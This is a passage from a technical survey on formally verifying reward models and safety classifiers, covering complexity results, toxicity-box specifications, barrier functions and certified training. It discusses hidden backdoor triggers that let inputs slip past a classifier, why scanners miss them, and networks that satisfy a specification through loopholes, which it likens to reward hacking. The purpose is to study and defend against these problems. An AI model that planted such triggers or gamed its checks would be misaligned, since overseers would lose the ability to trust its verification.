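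The size of the log depends on the number of final cases. Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per collision-avoidance network for the score requirement. If the log holds three 64-bit multipliers for each of the 300 units in each case, it takes up about 270 megabytes, compared with about 50 kilobytes for the network. Better bounds would shorten the log by reducing the number of splits. But with 40 undecided units and no case closed early, the same format would need about 8 petabytes. Unless NP = coNP, no format can avoid some blow-up of this kind in the worst case.

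The competition doesn't yet require such logs. Ladner and colleagues cite three papers on producing them, the earliest from 2022, and list a proof for every "proved" verdict as a longer-term goal.

### The trilemma

Every tool so far gives something up. Branch and bound can take exponential time, bounds without splitting leave true properties unproved, and sampling can miss violations. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that this is unavoidable. The paper considers procedures that take an AI system and declare it aligned or unaligned, and defines three properties they might have:

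- Soundness: the procedure never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it never rejects an aligned system.
- Tractability: its running time is polynomial in the size of the system.

Agarwal's trilemma is that no procedure can be sound, complete and tractable all at once, although any two are possible. For example, a procedure that certifies everything is complete and tractable but not sound.

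The argument has a computational half and a statistical half. The computational half says that a sound and complete procedure can't be tractable. For ReLU networks this follows from the known hardness results if P ≠ NP, since such a procedure would solve a coNP-complete problem in polynomial time. Like those results, it concerns the worst case, and it is compatible with solving all 186 collision-avoidance instances in under two minutes each. (For systems that can carry out any computation, Agarwal appeals to undecidability, but accepts that this doesn't apply to deployed language models with a fixed context window and finite precision.)

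According to the statistical half, a sound and tractable procedure can't be complete, and Agarwal claims that this would hold even if P = NP. In the proof, a polynomial-time procedure can run the system on only finitely many inputs. Some aligned system and some misaligned one give the same answers on all of them, so the procedure must return the same verdict for both. If it certifies both, it is unsound, and if it rejects both, it is incomplete.

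Two systems that give the same answers must get the same verdict only if the verifier has access only to their answers. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, so it can also read the system's parameters. In the paper's own example, a classifier with one parameter θ outputs 1 when its input, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, and Agarwal concludes that no verifier can tell them apart without a query in that gap. But a verifier that reads θ can compare it with 0.05 in one step, and this check is sound, complete and tractable.

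The claim about P = NP fails for the same reason. Certifying a ReLU network against a linear specification is in coNP, which would equal P if P = NP. These networks would then have a sound, complete and polynomial-time verifier, even though they have infinitely many possible inputs. A verifier that has the weights therefore faces only the computational barrier, not two independent ones.

Agarwal also offers an experiment as confirmation. A network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units learned to output at least 0.5 on a square of safe inputs. Interval bounds proved this for boxes covering up to 49% of the square but failed at 64% and above. On the full square, they guaranteed only an output of at least 0.0002. The successful proofs count against the statistical argument, since each covers infinitely many inputs without any queries. The failures show how loose interval bounds are. With two inputs,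 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, so solving one linear program per piece would settle the question exactly. Agarwal doesn't report the true minimum, so the property may be false on the larger boxes, in which case a complete verifier should reject it too.

The statistical half does apply to an auditor who can only submit inputs and read the scores. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) assumes that, in the worst case, a sound verifier that treats a language model as a black box needs a number of queries proportional to the number of possible texts. That bound doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, and faster computers or better algorithms can't reduce the number of queries.

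## How can "spurious" or "unsafe" be stated as a property to check?

Developers train reward models and constraint classifiers because nobody has a complete formula for "good" or "harmful". A developer with such a formula would not need the classifier. A reward model would still be useful for ranking acceptable responses, but the developer could easily remove its spurious high-reward inputs by giving the lowest possible score to every response that is bad under the formula.

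People verify partial properties, which are requirements that any sensible definition of "good" or "safe" would include and that can be written as a formula. Proving that a model meets one of these requirements rules out one kind of error, but other kinds remain possible.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, analyzes how hard it is to decide many such requirements for ReLU networks. The difficulty depends largely on the requirement's quantifiers, "for all" and "there is". Linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or" can fully describe a ReLU network. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that deciding statements of this kind is in coNP when they have a single block of "for all", and that each switch between "for all" and "there is" can move the problem up one level of the polynomial hierarchy.

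| Property | As a requirement on a reward model or constraint classifier | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold over a region | Every input in a given box scores at most τ | coNP-complete |
| Monotonicity | More speed never lowers the "unsafe" score | coNP-complete |
| Independence from a feature | Changing the author's name never changes the score | coNP-complete |
| Equivalence | The new model gives every input the same score as the old one | coNP-complete |
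| No hidden trigger | No fixed pattern gets every input past the classifier | detecting a trigger is Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Tolerance to weight errors | The threshold holds for all weights within 1% of the stored ones | ∀ℝ-complete |

### Requirements with a single "for all"

The properties so far have set a threshold over a region: for all x in A, R(x) ≤ τ. The region A stands in for the "bad" inputs. For the toast-carrying robot, A was the strip where speed is at least ¾. A proof for that strip doesn't cover a slow robot that crushes the toast, because that input lies outside A. If A also contains some good inputs, the requirement is too strict, because the model must give those low scores too.

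Monotonicity compares two inputs that differ in one feature. For a constraint classifier, it might require that the faster of two otherwise identical robot states is never rated safer. For the toast network, a natural version is that above speed ¾, going faster must never raise the score. The network violates this because, at half grip, its score rises from 1.5 at speed ¾ to 2 at full speed.

A monotonicity requirement needs no threshold, so a reward model's arbitrary zero point does not affect it. But a classifier that outputs 0 for everything is monotone and flags nothing, so monotonicity is more useful combined with a threshold. If a classifier is monotone in speed and flags every state at speed exactly ¾, it must also flag every faster state.

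Wurm's hardness proof for monotonicity is short. It starts from a ReLU network g(z) with values between 0 and 1 that reaches 1 somewhere if a given formula is satisfiable and is 0 everywhere otherwise. It then adds an input t between 0 and 1 and computes

max(0, g(z) − t).

If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output is always 0, so it never falls as t rises. If some z gives g(z) = 1, the output at that z falls from 1 to 0 as t goes from 0 to 1. A procedure that checks monotonicity in t can therefore decide satisfiability.

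Of these properties, independence from a feature is closest to the everyday meaning of "spurious", which is that the score depends on something it shouldn't. A verifier can check independence by comparing two copies of the network, whose inputs match except possibly in the forbidden feature, and determining whether their outputs can differ. An equivalence checker can therefore perform this check.

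Wurm warns that exact independence is too strict for trained networks. If the forbidden feature correlated with anything in the training data, the network will probably use it a little, and the requirement fails by a margin too small to matter. He suggests requiring instead that every output the network produces for one population has a close match among its outputs for the other. This condition has the form "for all x there is an x′", which puts it one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. A simpler relaxation, requiring that changing the feature never moves the score by more than some δ, avoids the extra level. It is still one "for all" over pairs of inputs, with linear conditions, so it stays in coNP by Wurm's membership lemma.

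With text, the harder part is defining "the same input except for one feature". Wu and colleagues found reward models that gave higher scores to answers in a typeset box, but no input coordinate represents the box. A specification would need a program that rewrites one format into the other, and a proof would cover only that program's rewrites.

Equivalence matters when a developer compresses a reward model or moves it to cheaper hardware. The original network serves as the specification, so no one has to define "good". If the two models are proved equivalent, the new one has every property of the old one, including its spurious high-reward inputs. For reward models, it makes sense to let the scores differ by a constant, since training doesn't determine that constant. Compression usually changes scores slightly, so a practical version would also allow a small tolerance, and the problem would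 still be in coNP.

### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a fixed pattern that makes a network give a particular answer whatever else the input contains. Someone who supplied training data could have planted it. The trigger might be a short string that makes a constraint classifier accept any text, or a phrase that raises every response's score above τ in a reward model.

This property is appealing partly because it doesn't require a definition of "harmful". If the classifier passes every text that contains a certain string, it is wrong as long as at least one of those texts is harmful.

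The question for a scanner is:

There is a pattern p such that, for all inputs x, the classifier passes x with p written into it.

The order of the quantifiers matters, because "for all x there is a p" would only mean that each text has some pattern that gets it through, and that pattern could differ between texts.

A classifier with two inputs illustrates the difficulty that the second quantifier adds. Let u be the position where the pattern goes and v the rest of the input. Suppose a network counts how many of the clauses (u or v) and (u or not-v) are true, and the classifier flags the input when the count exceeds 1.5. With u = 1, both clauses are true, so the classifier flags every input. With u = 0, exactly one clause is true whatever v is, so the classifier flags nothing and u = 0 is a trigger.

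We had to consider every value of v to confirm that. When hundreds of inputs replace v, even checking a proposed trigger is coNP-complete, whereas checking a counterexample to a threshold takes one run of the network.

Questions of this form belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ. A yes answer has short evidence, but checking it may require answering a coNP question. Σ₂ᵖ contains both NP and coNP, and most theorists believe it is larger than either. Wurm proves that detecting a trigger in a ReLU network is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the value at each position of the pattern comes from a finite alphabet. A scanner that makes only polynomially many calls to an ordinary verifier therefore can't always be right, unless complexity classes that theorists expect to be different are equal.

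The theorem doesn't directly cover transformers. With a fixed context window, the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, because one can guess the pattern and then check it against every possible remaining text, which is a coNP problem. Showing that the problem is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard would take a separate proof. In practice, even a search over three-token patterns is large. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives 2.1 × 10¹⁵ of them, and each would need its own proof over all texts.

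Practical scanners often let the pattern vary continuously so that they can follow gradients, which changes the property being checked. Wurm gives the example of the formula (u or not-u), which is true for both values of u, so neither value is a trigger. But in his network, neither u nor not-u counts as true at u = ½, and the output drops to 0. A continuous search would therefore report a trigger in a clean network. A search over the vectors that represent tokens could make the same mistake by finding a vector that belongs to no token. It is an open question whether the continuous problem is as hard as the discrete one.

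A proof that no trigger exists also doesn't rule out a string that gets every harmful text but one past the classifier, because this definition requires a trigger to work on all of them. Auditors would rather bound the success rate. Wurm cites a procedure by Pham and Sun that does this for patterns of a given shape by combining sampling with computed bounds.

If the unsafe region can be specified, proving the classifier sound over all of it, including inputs that carry patterns, also rules out triggers. Checking this stronger property is only coNP-complete. The trigger question is therefore most useful when the unsafe region can't be specified, or when the classifier is already known to miss some unsafe inputs.

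Cryptographers have also shown, under standard assumptions, that no efficient procedure can detect certain planted backdoors. By contrast, a worst-case result such as Wurm's shows only that some networks are hard to check, and leaves open whether a tamperer could easily produce one.

### Errors in the weights

All these requirements apply to one fixed set of weights. But memory faults can flip bits, and analog chips store every weight with a small error. A developer might therefore want a proof that R(x) ≤ τ for all x in A and for all weights within some tolerance of their intended values.

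In the toast network, suppose every weight may be off by 1% while the constants stay exact. The worst case raises both weights in the first unit to 1.01 and its output weight to 2.02, and lowers the grip weight in the second unit to 1.98. The second unit then switches on slightly later, at a grip of 1/1.98, or about 0.505. At that grip and full speed the score is

2.02 × (1.01 × 0.505 + 1.01 − 0.5) ≈ 2.06.

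The exact network's output never exceeds 2, but a proof for τ = 2 doesn't apply once the errors are included. The requirement still holds for τ = 2.1.

This example is easy because we can see which way to push each weight, but the general problem is ∀ℝ-complete. The class ∀ℝ consists of problems that reduce to checking whether polynomial conditions hold for all real numbers, and it is the counterpart of ∃ℝ, which we discussed in connection with training. With fixed weights, a network multiplies unknown inputs by known numbers, so fixing the activation pattern leaves a linear program. If the weights can also vary, the second layer multiplies unknown weights by unknown outputs of the first. Even with the input fixed at 1, two successive weights a and b give the output ab, and a condition such as ab = 1 describes a curve that no linear program can represent.

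Wurm shows that the problem stays this hard when the tolerances shrink as the network grows, so more precise hardware doesn't make it easy. His proof needs some weights to appear in two places, as they do in convolutional networks and transformers, which apply the same weights at every position. The problem's complexity is still unknown when each weight appears only once, and when only one weight is wrong.

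Ordinary rounding doesn't raise the difficulty this much, because a verifier can take the rounded network as its input. The harder complexity class applies when the errors are unknown. A proof of tolerance shows that a network still meets its specification despite hardware faults, but it doesn't make the specification a better description of "bad".

### Boxes around toxic texts

For language, Kezins and colleagues used examples in place of a definition. They took 10,000 toxic texts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset of hate speech, and drew boxes around the vectors that these texts produce at the input to the last layer of their BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B classifiers. For Llama, each vector has 4,096 coordinates. The specification required every point in a box to score above the threshold.

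The last layer computes σ(w·x + b), so the lowest score in a box with limits lᵢ and uᵢ has a closed form:

lowest score = σ( b + Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) ).

A box in 4,096 dimensions has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ corners, but finding the worst one takes only about 4,096 steps.

The orientation of the box can affect whether it passes. Suppose w = (2, −1), b = 0, and two toxic texts have the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 4). Both give a sum of 2 and a score of 0.88. The smallest upright box around them also contains (1, 4), where the sum is −2 and the score is 0.12. This box fails at a threshold of 0.48, even though neither text is near that corner. A box tilted to follow the line between the two points shrinks to the segment joining them, where every point scores 0.88, so it passes.

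Kezins and colleagues therefore rotated their boxes to follow the main directions of the data and applied the same rotation to the weights, which leaves every score unchanged. They tried both a single box for all the texts and several smaller boxes around clusters of similar vectors. The specification failed for all three classifiers in every configuration.

The single boxes were certain to fail, because each box contains all the vectors it was drawn around and each classifier had already scored at least one of those 10,000 texts below its threshold. Running the classifier on the texts would have revealed the same failure without computing a minimum. The smaller boxes had a better chance of passing because the clustering method can leave out outliers. A more informative experiment would remove the texts that a classifier already misses and test whether a box around the rest passes.

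The lower threshold for each classifier was set so that it missed none of 100 harmful test texts. The GPT-2 classifier, whose lower threshold was 0.15, still gave one of the 10,000 texts a score of 0.002. A classifier that misses none of 100 random texts can still have a miss rate of about 3%. The developers had also trained the classifiers on a different dataset, AEGIS 2.0, so ToxiGen may contain kinds of toxicity that the classifiers had rarely seen.

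#### How much of the harm the boxes contain

To test whether a box captures toxicity in general, Kezins and colleagues drew boxes around 9,900 of the texts and tested them on 100 held-out toxic texts and 100 harmless ones. The single box for Llama contained only 23% of the held-out toxic texts. Even if that box had passed, the proof would not have covered the other 77%. Several smaller boxes raised the figure to 28% at best, but precision, their measure of how well a box keeps harmless texts out, fell from 89% to about 64%.

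They attribute the low figure to the way Llama spreads its representations of harm over a wide area. The number of dimensions may explain much of it. Take one direction and 9,900 old texts. A new text from the same source falls outside their range only if it is the highest or lowest of all 9,901, which has a probability of 2/9,901. If the 4,096 directions were independent, the chance of staying inside the box in all of them would be

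(1 − 2/9,901)⁴⁰⁹⁶ ≈ 44%.

So a box of this kind would miss more than half of new texts even if nothing about them were unusual. The standard GPT-2 has 768 coordinates, and the same formula predicts 86% coverage for it, close to the 83% its box achieved. This is only a rough guide because the coordinates aren't independent, but it suggests that boxes will cover less as models get wider unless the number of examples also grows.

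The GPT-2 box has the opposite problem. Its precision was only 56%, so it contained between 44 and 65 of the 100 harmless texts, depending on the definition of precision. To pass, the classifier would have had to flag all of these harmless texts, so failing may be the right behaviour.

#### Probabilities in place of proofs

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell-shaped distributions, fitted to the same vectors. A weighted sum of Gaussian coordinates is itself Gaussian, so the probability that a point drawn from the fitted distribution scores above the threshold also has a closed form.

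| Classifier | Threshold with the best balance of errors | Coverage | Lower threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 0.15 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 0.80 | 80% |
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 0.13 | 100% |

BERT's figure is low because its scores for toxic texts are bunched around its threshold, so a small change in the threshold affects many of them. Its mixture is a single Gaussian with 55% of its mass above a score of 0.48 and practically all of it above 0.13, so its centre must correspond to a score of about 0.5.

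These percentages are averages over a fitted distribution, so they don't rule out exceptions. BERT's 100% is rounded, and one of the real texts scored 0.070, well below 0.13. The percentages also don't measure what share of toxic texts a classifier catches. One could measure that directly by scoring the 10,000 texts, without assuming that their vectors follow a bell shape.

#### From the last layer back to text

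A failing point might not correspond to any text, and Kezins and colleagues have no way to turn such a point back into a prompt, so a developer can't inspect the failure or add it to the training data.

Proving that a box passes would show that the last layer flags every vector in it. A guarantee about toxic texts would also need a proof that the rest of the network sends every such text into the box. This second proof would involve the whole transformer and need a definition of "toxic text", which is what the box was supposed to replace. Without the second proof, the guarantee applies only to texts whose vectors someone has already checked. Kinds of harm absent from the examples, such as encouragement of self-harm or help with weapons, get no box.

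### Unsafe sets with a shape

Robot designers can state the property more easily, because they can often describe the unsafe set geometrically. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) studied simulated robots that had to reach a target without hitting anything. A typical rule is that the robot must not turn left when there is an obstacle just to its left. Both parts of the rule are conditions on the network's numerical inputs or outputs.

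They trained more than 250 policies for each of two tasks and examined the best five for one task. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs on which each of them broke the safety rules. These networks choose actions rather than classify inputs, but the specification has the same form, and no one had to collect examples of collisions to write it.

With a formula for "unsafe" available, it may seem pointless to learn a constraint function. The formula, however, describes only states that are already unsafe. A cart rolling towards the end of its track at high speed is still on the track, but it may no longer be able to stop. Engineers therefore train a barrier function B, which should be at least 0 only in states from which the machine can stay safe forever. It has to meet two conditions:

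- For every unsafe state x, B(x) < 0.
- For every state with B(x) ≥ 0, some permitted control action makes dB/dt ≥ −B(x).

The first is the sound-classifier requirement with the sign reversed. The second limits how fast B can fall, and that limit approaches 0 as B does, so B never becomes negative.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen et al., 2025) proves both conditions for a cart balancing a pole. The state has four variables: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn. The unsafe set contains every state in which the cart is more than 2 units from the centre. The barrier is a network with two layers of 64 units. The verifier computes linear bounds on the network and its gradient, and splits the state space wherever these bounds are too loose. It certified this barrier and five others over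 their whole state spaces, each in at most 2,147 seconds (about 36 minutes) on a consumer graphics card.

This proof covers every state within the chosen limits, and each of those states is physically meaningful, but the proof depends on the equations of motion. If the real cart has more friction or a weaker motor than the equations assume, it may violate the second condition.

The time needed to verify a barrier rises quickly with the number of state variables. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) checked 24 learned barriers for systems with two to six variables and found seven to be false. Verifying a barrier with 20 ReLU units for a six-variable system took about 5,100 times as long as verifying one with 32 units for a two-variable system.

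A suitable specification can remove this growth. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, consider systems in which a larger state now never leads to a smaller state later, as when more cars on a road network lead to at least as much traffic afterwards. They also require that if a state is unsafe, every state at least as large in all variables is unsafe too. Under these two conditions, a safe system always has a monotone barrier, and the verifier needs to check only the extreme points of finitely many cells. They certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659. A traffic jam fits the second condition well, but a collision usually doesn't, because a robot that moves further in the same direction can get past the obstacle.

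A simple shape doesn't guarantee that a proof is feasible. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) trained a barrier for a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables and spherical obstacles. They checked it only on samples and call the result a statistical estimate, not a proof.

They also show how a specification can fail by omitting relevant information. To reuse one barrier for many obstacles, they describe the drone's state relative to each obstacle and apply the barrier to each one separately. In a simpler aircraft model, one version of these coordinates includes distance and speed but not whether the obstacle is above or below. An aircraft rising towards an obstacle can brake only by cutting thrust and letting gravity slow it, while one descending towards an obstacle can use its engines. The two situations can have identical coordinates, so any function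 of those coordinates gives both the same value, and in simulation the aircraft flew into obstacles.

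## Can reward models and classifiers be built so that certification is cheap?

Unless P = NP, the hardness theorems rule out a verifier that is fast on all ReLU networks. But developers can choose to train a kind of model that is easy to check, though this usually reduces accuracy.

### Linear rewards

The most drastic restriction is a reward that is a weighted sum of k features chosen by people:

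R(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₖφₖ(x).

If each feature can take any value between a lower and an upper limit, finding the highest score takes only k steps. Kezins and colleagues ran the same calculation on the last layer of their classifiers.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) defends linear rewards as easy to interpret and, following a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell, as generally sufficient, because any nonlinearity can go into the features. Its method fits the weights by asking people to compare trajectories. If someone prefers A to B, the weights w must satisfy w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0, where φ gives a trajectory's features. Each answer rules out some weights, and after many answers the remaining ones form a polytope, a region with flat sides. An auditor can then solve a linear program to check whether any of the remaining weights would rank a given bad trajectory above a given good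 one.

However, certifying a linear reward takes little computation only when people know which combinations of feature values real inputs can produce. For example, the toast-carrying network is linear in the outputs of its two ReLU units, but maximising over each output separately gives only the loose bound of 3 from the first section.

### A short test of a robot's values

With known features, an auditor can even check whether a robot's reward leads to the behaviour a person wants. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call a robot aligned in a given environment if its policy is optimal under the person's reward. They assume that the robot always acts optimally for some reward of its own, that both rewards are linear in the same known features, and that the person can write down their own weights. The test then works as follows:

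1. For each state, take an action a that is optimal under the person's reward and an action b that isn't. Compute the total of each feature that the robot can expect after a and after b, and subtract the second list from the first.
2. Collect these differences as the rows of a matrix Δ, and use linear programming to drop the redundant rows.
3. Ask the robot for the reward of at most k suitable states, and solve the resulting linear equations for its weights w′.
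4. If every entry of Δw′ is positive, the robot is aligned.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by crossing two dry cells and one water cell, or by taking a detour over six dry cells. The person's reward is −1 for each dry cell and −50 for each water cell. The detour has four more dry cells and one fewer water cell, so the row is (4, −1). The person's weights give −4 + 50 = 46, which is positive. A robot with weights −1 and −10 gets 6 and passes, although its reward is quite different from the person's. A robot with weights −1 and −3 gets −1 and fails.

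The result holds only for that environment. If the detour were 14 cells long, the row would be (12, −1), and the robot that had passed would get −2 and walk into the water.

Brown and colleagues also replaced the reward queries with questions about which of two trajectories the robot prefers. In a small grid world with a goal, dry land and water, two questions were enough to verify any robot that meets the assumptions. When the person can't write down their weights, the test becomes approximate. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed six questions. In a pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy reached 72%.

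Brown and colleagues name shared linear features as their biggest assumption, and neural reward models violate it. A linear reward over k known features is determined by k weights, so k answers are enough to recover it. A neural reward has perhaps a million unknown weights, and a slightly larger network can match the intended function on every tested input but differ on others.

The features may come from a neural network, with a linear layer on top. The test then verifies the linear layer, provided that the person's values are a weighted sum of the learned features. But if the feature that responds to helpful answers also responds to a stray bracket, the weights can pass the test even though the model gives the bracket a high score.

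One of their theorems does cover nonlinear rewards. Two queries are enough to determine whether a robot is aligned, up to a chosen tolerance, in every environment with the same states and reward. But each query places the robot in an environment of the tester's own design and returns the robot's entire optimal policy, which gives an action for every state. For a language model, the states would include every possible text, so the policy returned by a single query would be far too long to read.

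### Monotone networks

Deciding whether a finished ReLU network is monotone is coNP-complete, as the previous section explained, but building monotonicity in is easy. If no weight in the network is negative, raising an input can never lower the output. Take the constraint classifier

C(x₁, x₂) = σ(4 max(0, x₂ − ¼) + max(0, x₁ − ½) − 1),

where x₁ is grip and x₂ is speed, and every speed of at least ¾ is unsafe. The lowest score in the unsafe strip must be at its lowest corner, with no grip and speed ¾. There C equals σ(1), or about 0.73. One run of the network therefore proves the classifier sound for t = 0.7, and it would still take one run with a thousand inputs.

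Such a network can express a much narrower range of functions. Its score before σ can only curve upwards, so each further step in speed must add at least as much to the score as the one before. Hidden units that level off at the top remove this limit, but the score is still monotone. People liked a firmer grip on the toast only until the toast broke, so a reward model that is monotone in grip would be wrong on one side of that point. A developer could impose the restriction on speed alone, and the auditor would then fix speed at its limit and search over grip. For text, it is hard to name any input coordinate that should only raise the score.

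### Lipschitz bounds and grids

A function R has Lipschitz constant L if, for all inputs x and y,

|R(x) − R(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖.

Here ‖x − y‖ is the largest difference in any coordinate, and L is the smallest number for which this holds. For the toast network, L is 6, because on the steepest piece (2 − 4x₁ + 2x₂) lowering grip and raising speed by the same small step changes the score by six times that step.

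Such a constant turns a finite number of tests into a proof. Cut the box into cells of width h and run the network at the centre of each cell. No point is further than h/2 from a centre, so

highest score in the box ≤ highest score at a centre + L · h/2.

Dividing the toast network's square into four cells along each side gives 16 centres. The highest-scoring one has grip ⅜ and speed ⅞, and scores 1.5. No input can therefore score above 1.5 + 6 × ⅛ = 2.25, which proves the requirement for τ = 2.5. To prove it for τ = 2.1, we need ten cells along each side. The highest score at a centre is then 1.8, so no input can score above 1.8 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1.

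In general, if m is the margin between the highest checked score and τ, a box with d sides of length 1 needs about (L/2m)ᵈ points. In the last example that is 10ᵈ. At 10,000 runs a second, the time grows like this:

| Inputs | Points to check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.01 seconds |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10 seconds |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 12 days |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 320 million years |

So a bounded Lipschitz constant makes global audits fast for a robot with a few sensors but helps little with the 2,048 inputs in *OR Else*. A local guarantee takes only one run in any number of dimensions. If a bad input scores 1, every input within 1.5/6 = 0.25 of it scores at most 2.5.

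Certification also requires knowing L. Computing L exactly is NP-hard, but an upper bound is easy to compute. Each unit has a sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights, and the bound is the product of the largest such sum in each layer. For the toast network, this gives 2 × 5 = 10. Using this looser bound raises the number of points needed for τ = 2.1 from 100 to 900. A developer can keep the product small by rescaling the weights during training.

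This limits how sharply the model can distinguish similar inputs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 95% preference needs a score gap of about 3. If two responses should have that gap and their vectors are only 0.1 apart, L must be at least 30. Such pairs are easy to imagine, since inserting "not" can turn good advice into bad. Dividing all scores by 30 would reduce L to 1 but also shrink the gaps and the margin m by the same factor, so certification would be no easier.

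### Training on interval bounds

Certified training uses an ordinary network but changes its training objective. The developer defines a box of inputs around each training example, computes a bound on the worst score in the box, and trains on that bound, either alone or together with the actual score.

The usual bound comes from intervals. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for one layer with weights W and constants b. If the inputs to the layer have centres μ and half-widths r, then

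new centre = Wμ + b, new half-width = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then applies to both ends of each interval.

Take a box around half grip and speed 0.9, with half-width 0.1 in each direction. The first unit of the toast network has centre 0.9 and half-width 0.2, so it lies between 0.7 and 1.1. The second has centre 0 and half-width 0.2, so after the ReLU it lies between 0 and 0.2. The score is therefore at most 2 × 1.1 − 3 × 0 = 2.2. If every state in this box is bad and τ is 1.5, the training loss penalises the excess of 0.7. Gradient descent can reduce the bound because it is a simple function of the weights. Lowering the first unit's output weight from 2 to 1.3 would bring the bound down to 1.43, which proves the requirement for the whole box. The same change would also cut the score of a good state, half grip and half speed, from 1 to 0.65.

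Sometimes a network can get a tighter bound without changing any score. At full speed, the toast network computes 2 max(0, x₁ + ½) − 3 max(0, 2x₁ − 1), and intervals bound it by 3 over all grips. The formula

2 − 2 max(0, ½ − x₁) − 4 max(0, x₁ − ½)

gives the same score at every grip, and its interval bound is exactly 2. Certified training rewards weights of the second kind.

Such weights don't always exist. For example, no ReLU network with one hidden layer has exact interval bounds on every interval for a score of one input that rises, then falls, then rises again. Each hidden unit in such a network contributes a term that only rises or only falls. For the bounds to be exact around both the peak and the dip, the falling terms must be flat everywhere except between the peak and the dip. But a ReLU term has a single bend, so a falling term either falls from the start of the range or keeps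 falling to the end. A second hidden layer solves this particular problem by levelling the terms off.

Other convex relaxations are usually tighter than intervals, though intervals apply to more kinds of network, according to *Position* (2025). The tightness of these relaxations is also limited. On the toast network's full square, no method that relaxes each unit separately can give a tighter bound than the 2.25 from the best linear bounds.

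Surprisingly, training works best with the loosest relaxation, interval bounds. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to their relative smoothness and continuity, which make them easier to optimise. Tighter relaxations allow networks to represent more, but are harder to train with. The best current methods combine the interval loss with the loss on the worst input that a quick search finds in the box.

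#### What it costs in accuracy

De Palma compared certified training with adversarial training, which uses only the search. The networks classified small photographs into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and each colour value could change by up to 2/255 or 8/255. Both kinds of network had the same seven-layer design, and a complete verifier had up to 600 seconds per image.

| Allowed change | Training | Correct on clean images | Correct under attack | Proved correct |
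|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | certified | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

(The last column covers only the first 500 test images.)

The adversarially trained networks resisted attacks slightly better, yet the verifier could prove almost nothing about them. Certified training mainly makes a network's robustness easier to prove, and for perturbations of size 8/255 it lowers ordinary accuracy by 23 percentage points. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at this size, where architectures with a built-in Lipschitz constant of 1 do better.

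In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned four certified training methods with the same automated procedure and compared them over the full range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. For input changes of up to 8/255, the newer methods improved only marginally on the first interval-based method, which still gave some of the best trade-offs. For smaller changes, the newer methods were clearly better.

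Kaulen and colleagues also found that published figures are too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images. Tuning on separate images gave worse results in every case. Checking the best networks from one method took 1,311 hours of computing. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours, and the same networks still ranked highest.

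These results are encouraging for reward models only in small neighbourhoods of known inputs. A search for spurious high rewards has to cover a region far larger than a change of 8/255, and the loss of accuracy already grows steeply between 2/255 and 8/255. The training also does not guarantee success on text, as the failures of the text classifiers in the 2026 verifier competition showed.

#### Passing the specification by its loopholes

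A network trained to satisfy a specification may do so in ways nobody wanted. Leike and colleagues warn of this for models trained to be easier to verify against a learned specification, and compare it to reward hacking.

Suppose the toast network learns to give every state with speed of at least ¾ a score of at most 1.5. Training could achieve this with a sharp drop in score at ¾, leaving the highest scores at speed 0.74, which is hardly safer. The proof would be correct, but an agent trained on the reward would carry toast at 0.74. If another neural network supplies the specification, training may also exploit that network's mistakes, such as a dangerous state that it fails to classify as bad. As with reward hacking, Leike and colleagues propose updating the specification with human feedback throughout training.

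### A guarantee about the training signal

Some guarantees take little computation to certify because they cover much less. In a common way of training language models, the developer samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with the reward model, and subtracts the average score from each. The result for response j is its advantage, Aⱼ. Training makes the response more likely if Aⱼ is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error in the sign changes the response's likelihood in the wrong direction.

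Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how far the reward model would have to change before a sign flips. They consider changes only to the reward head, the final layer that turns a response's vector h into the score w · h + b. Adding δ to the weights w changes the advantage by δ · (hⱼ − h̄), where h̄ is the average vector of the sampled responses. The size of this change is at most the length of δ times the length of hⱼ − h̄. The sign therefore can't flip as long as δ is shorter than

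Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖,

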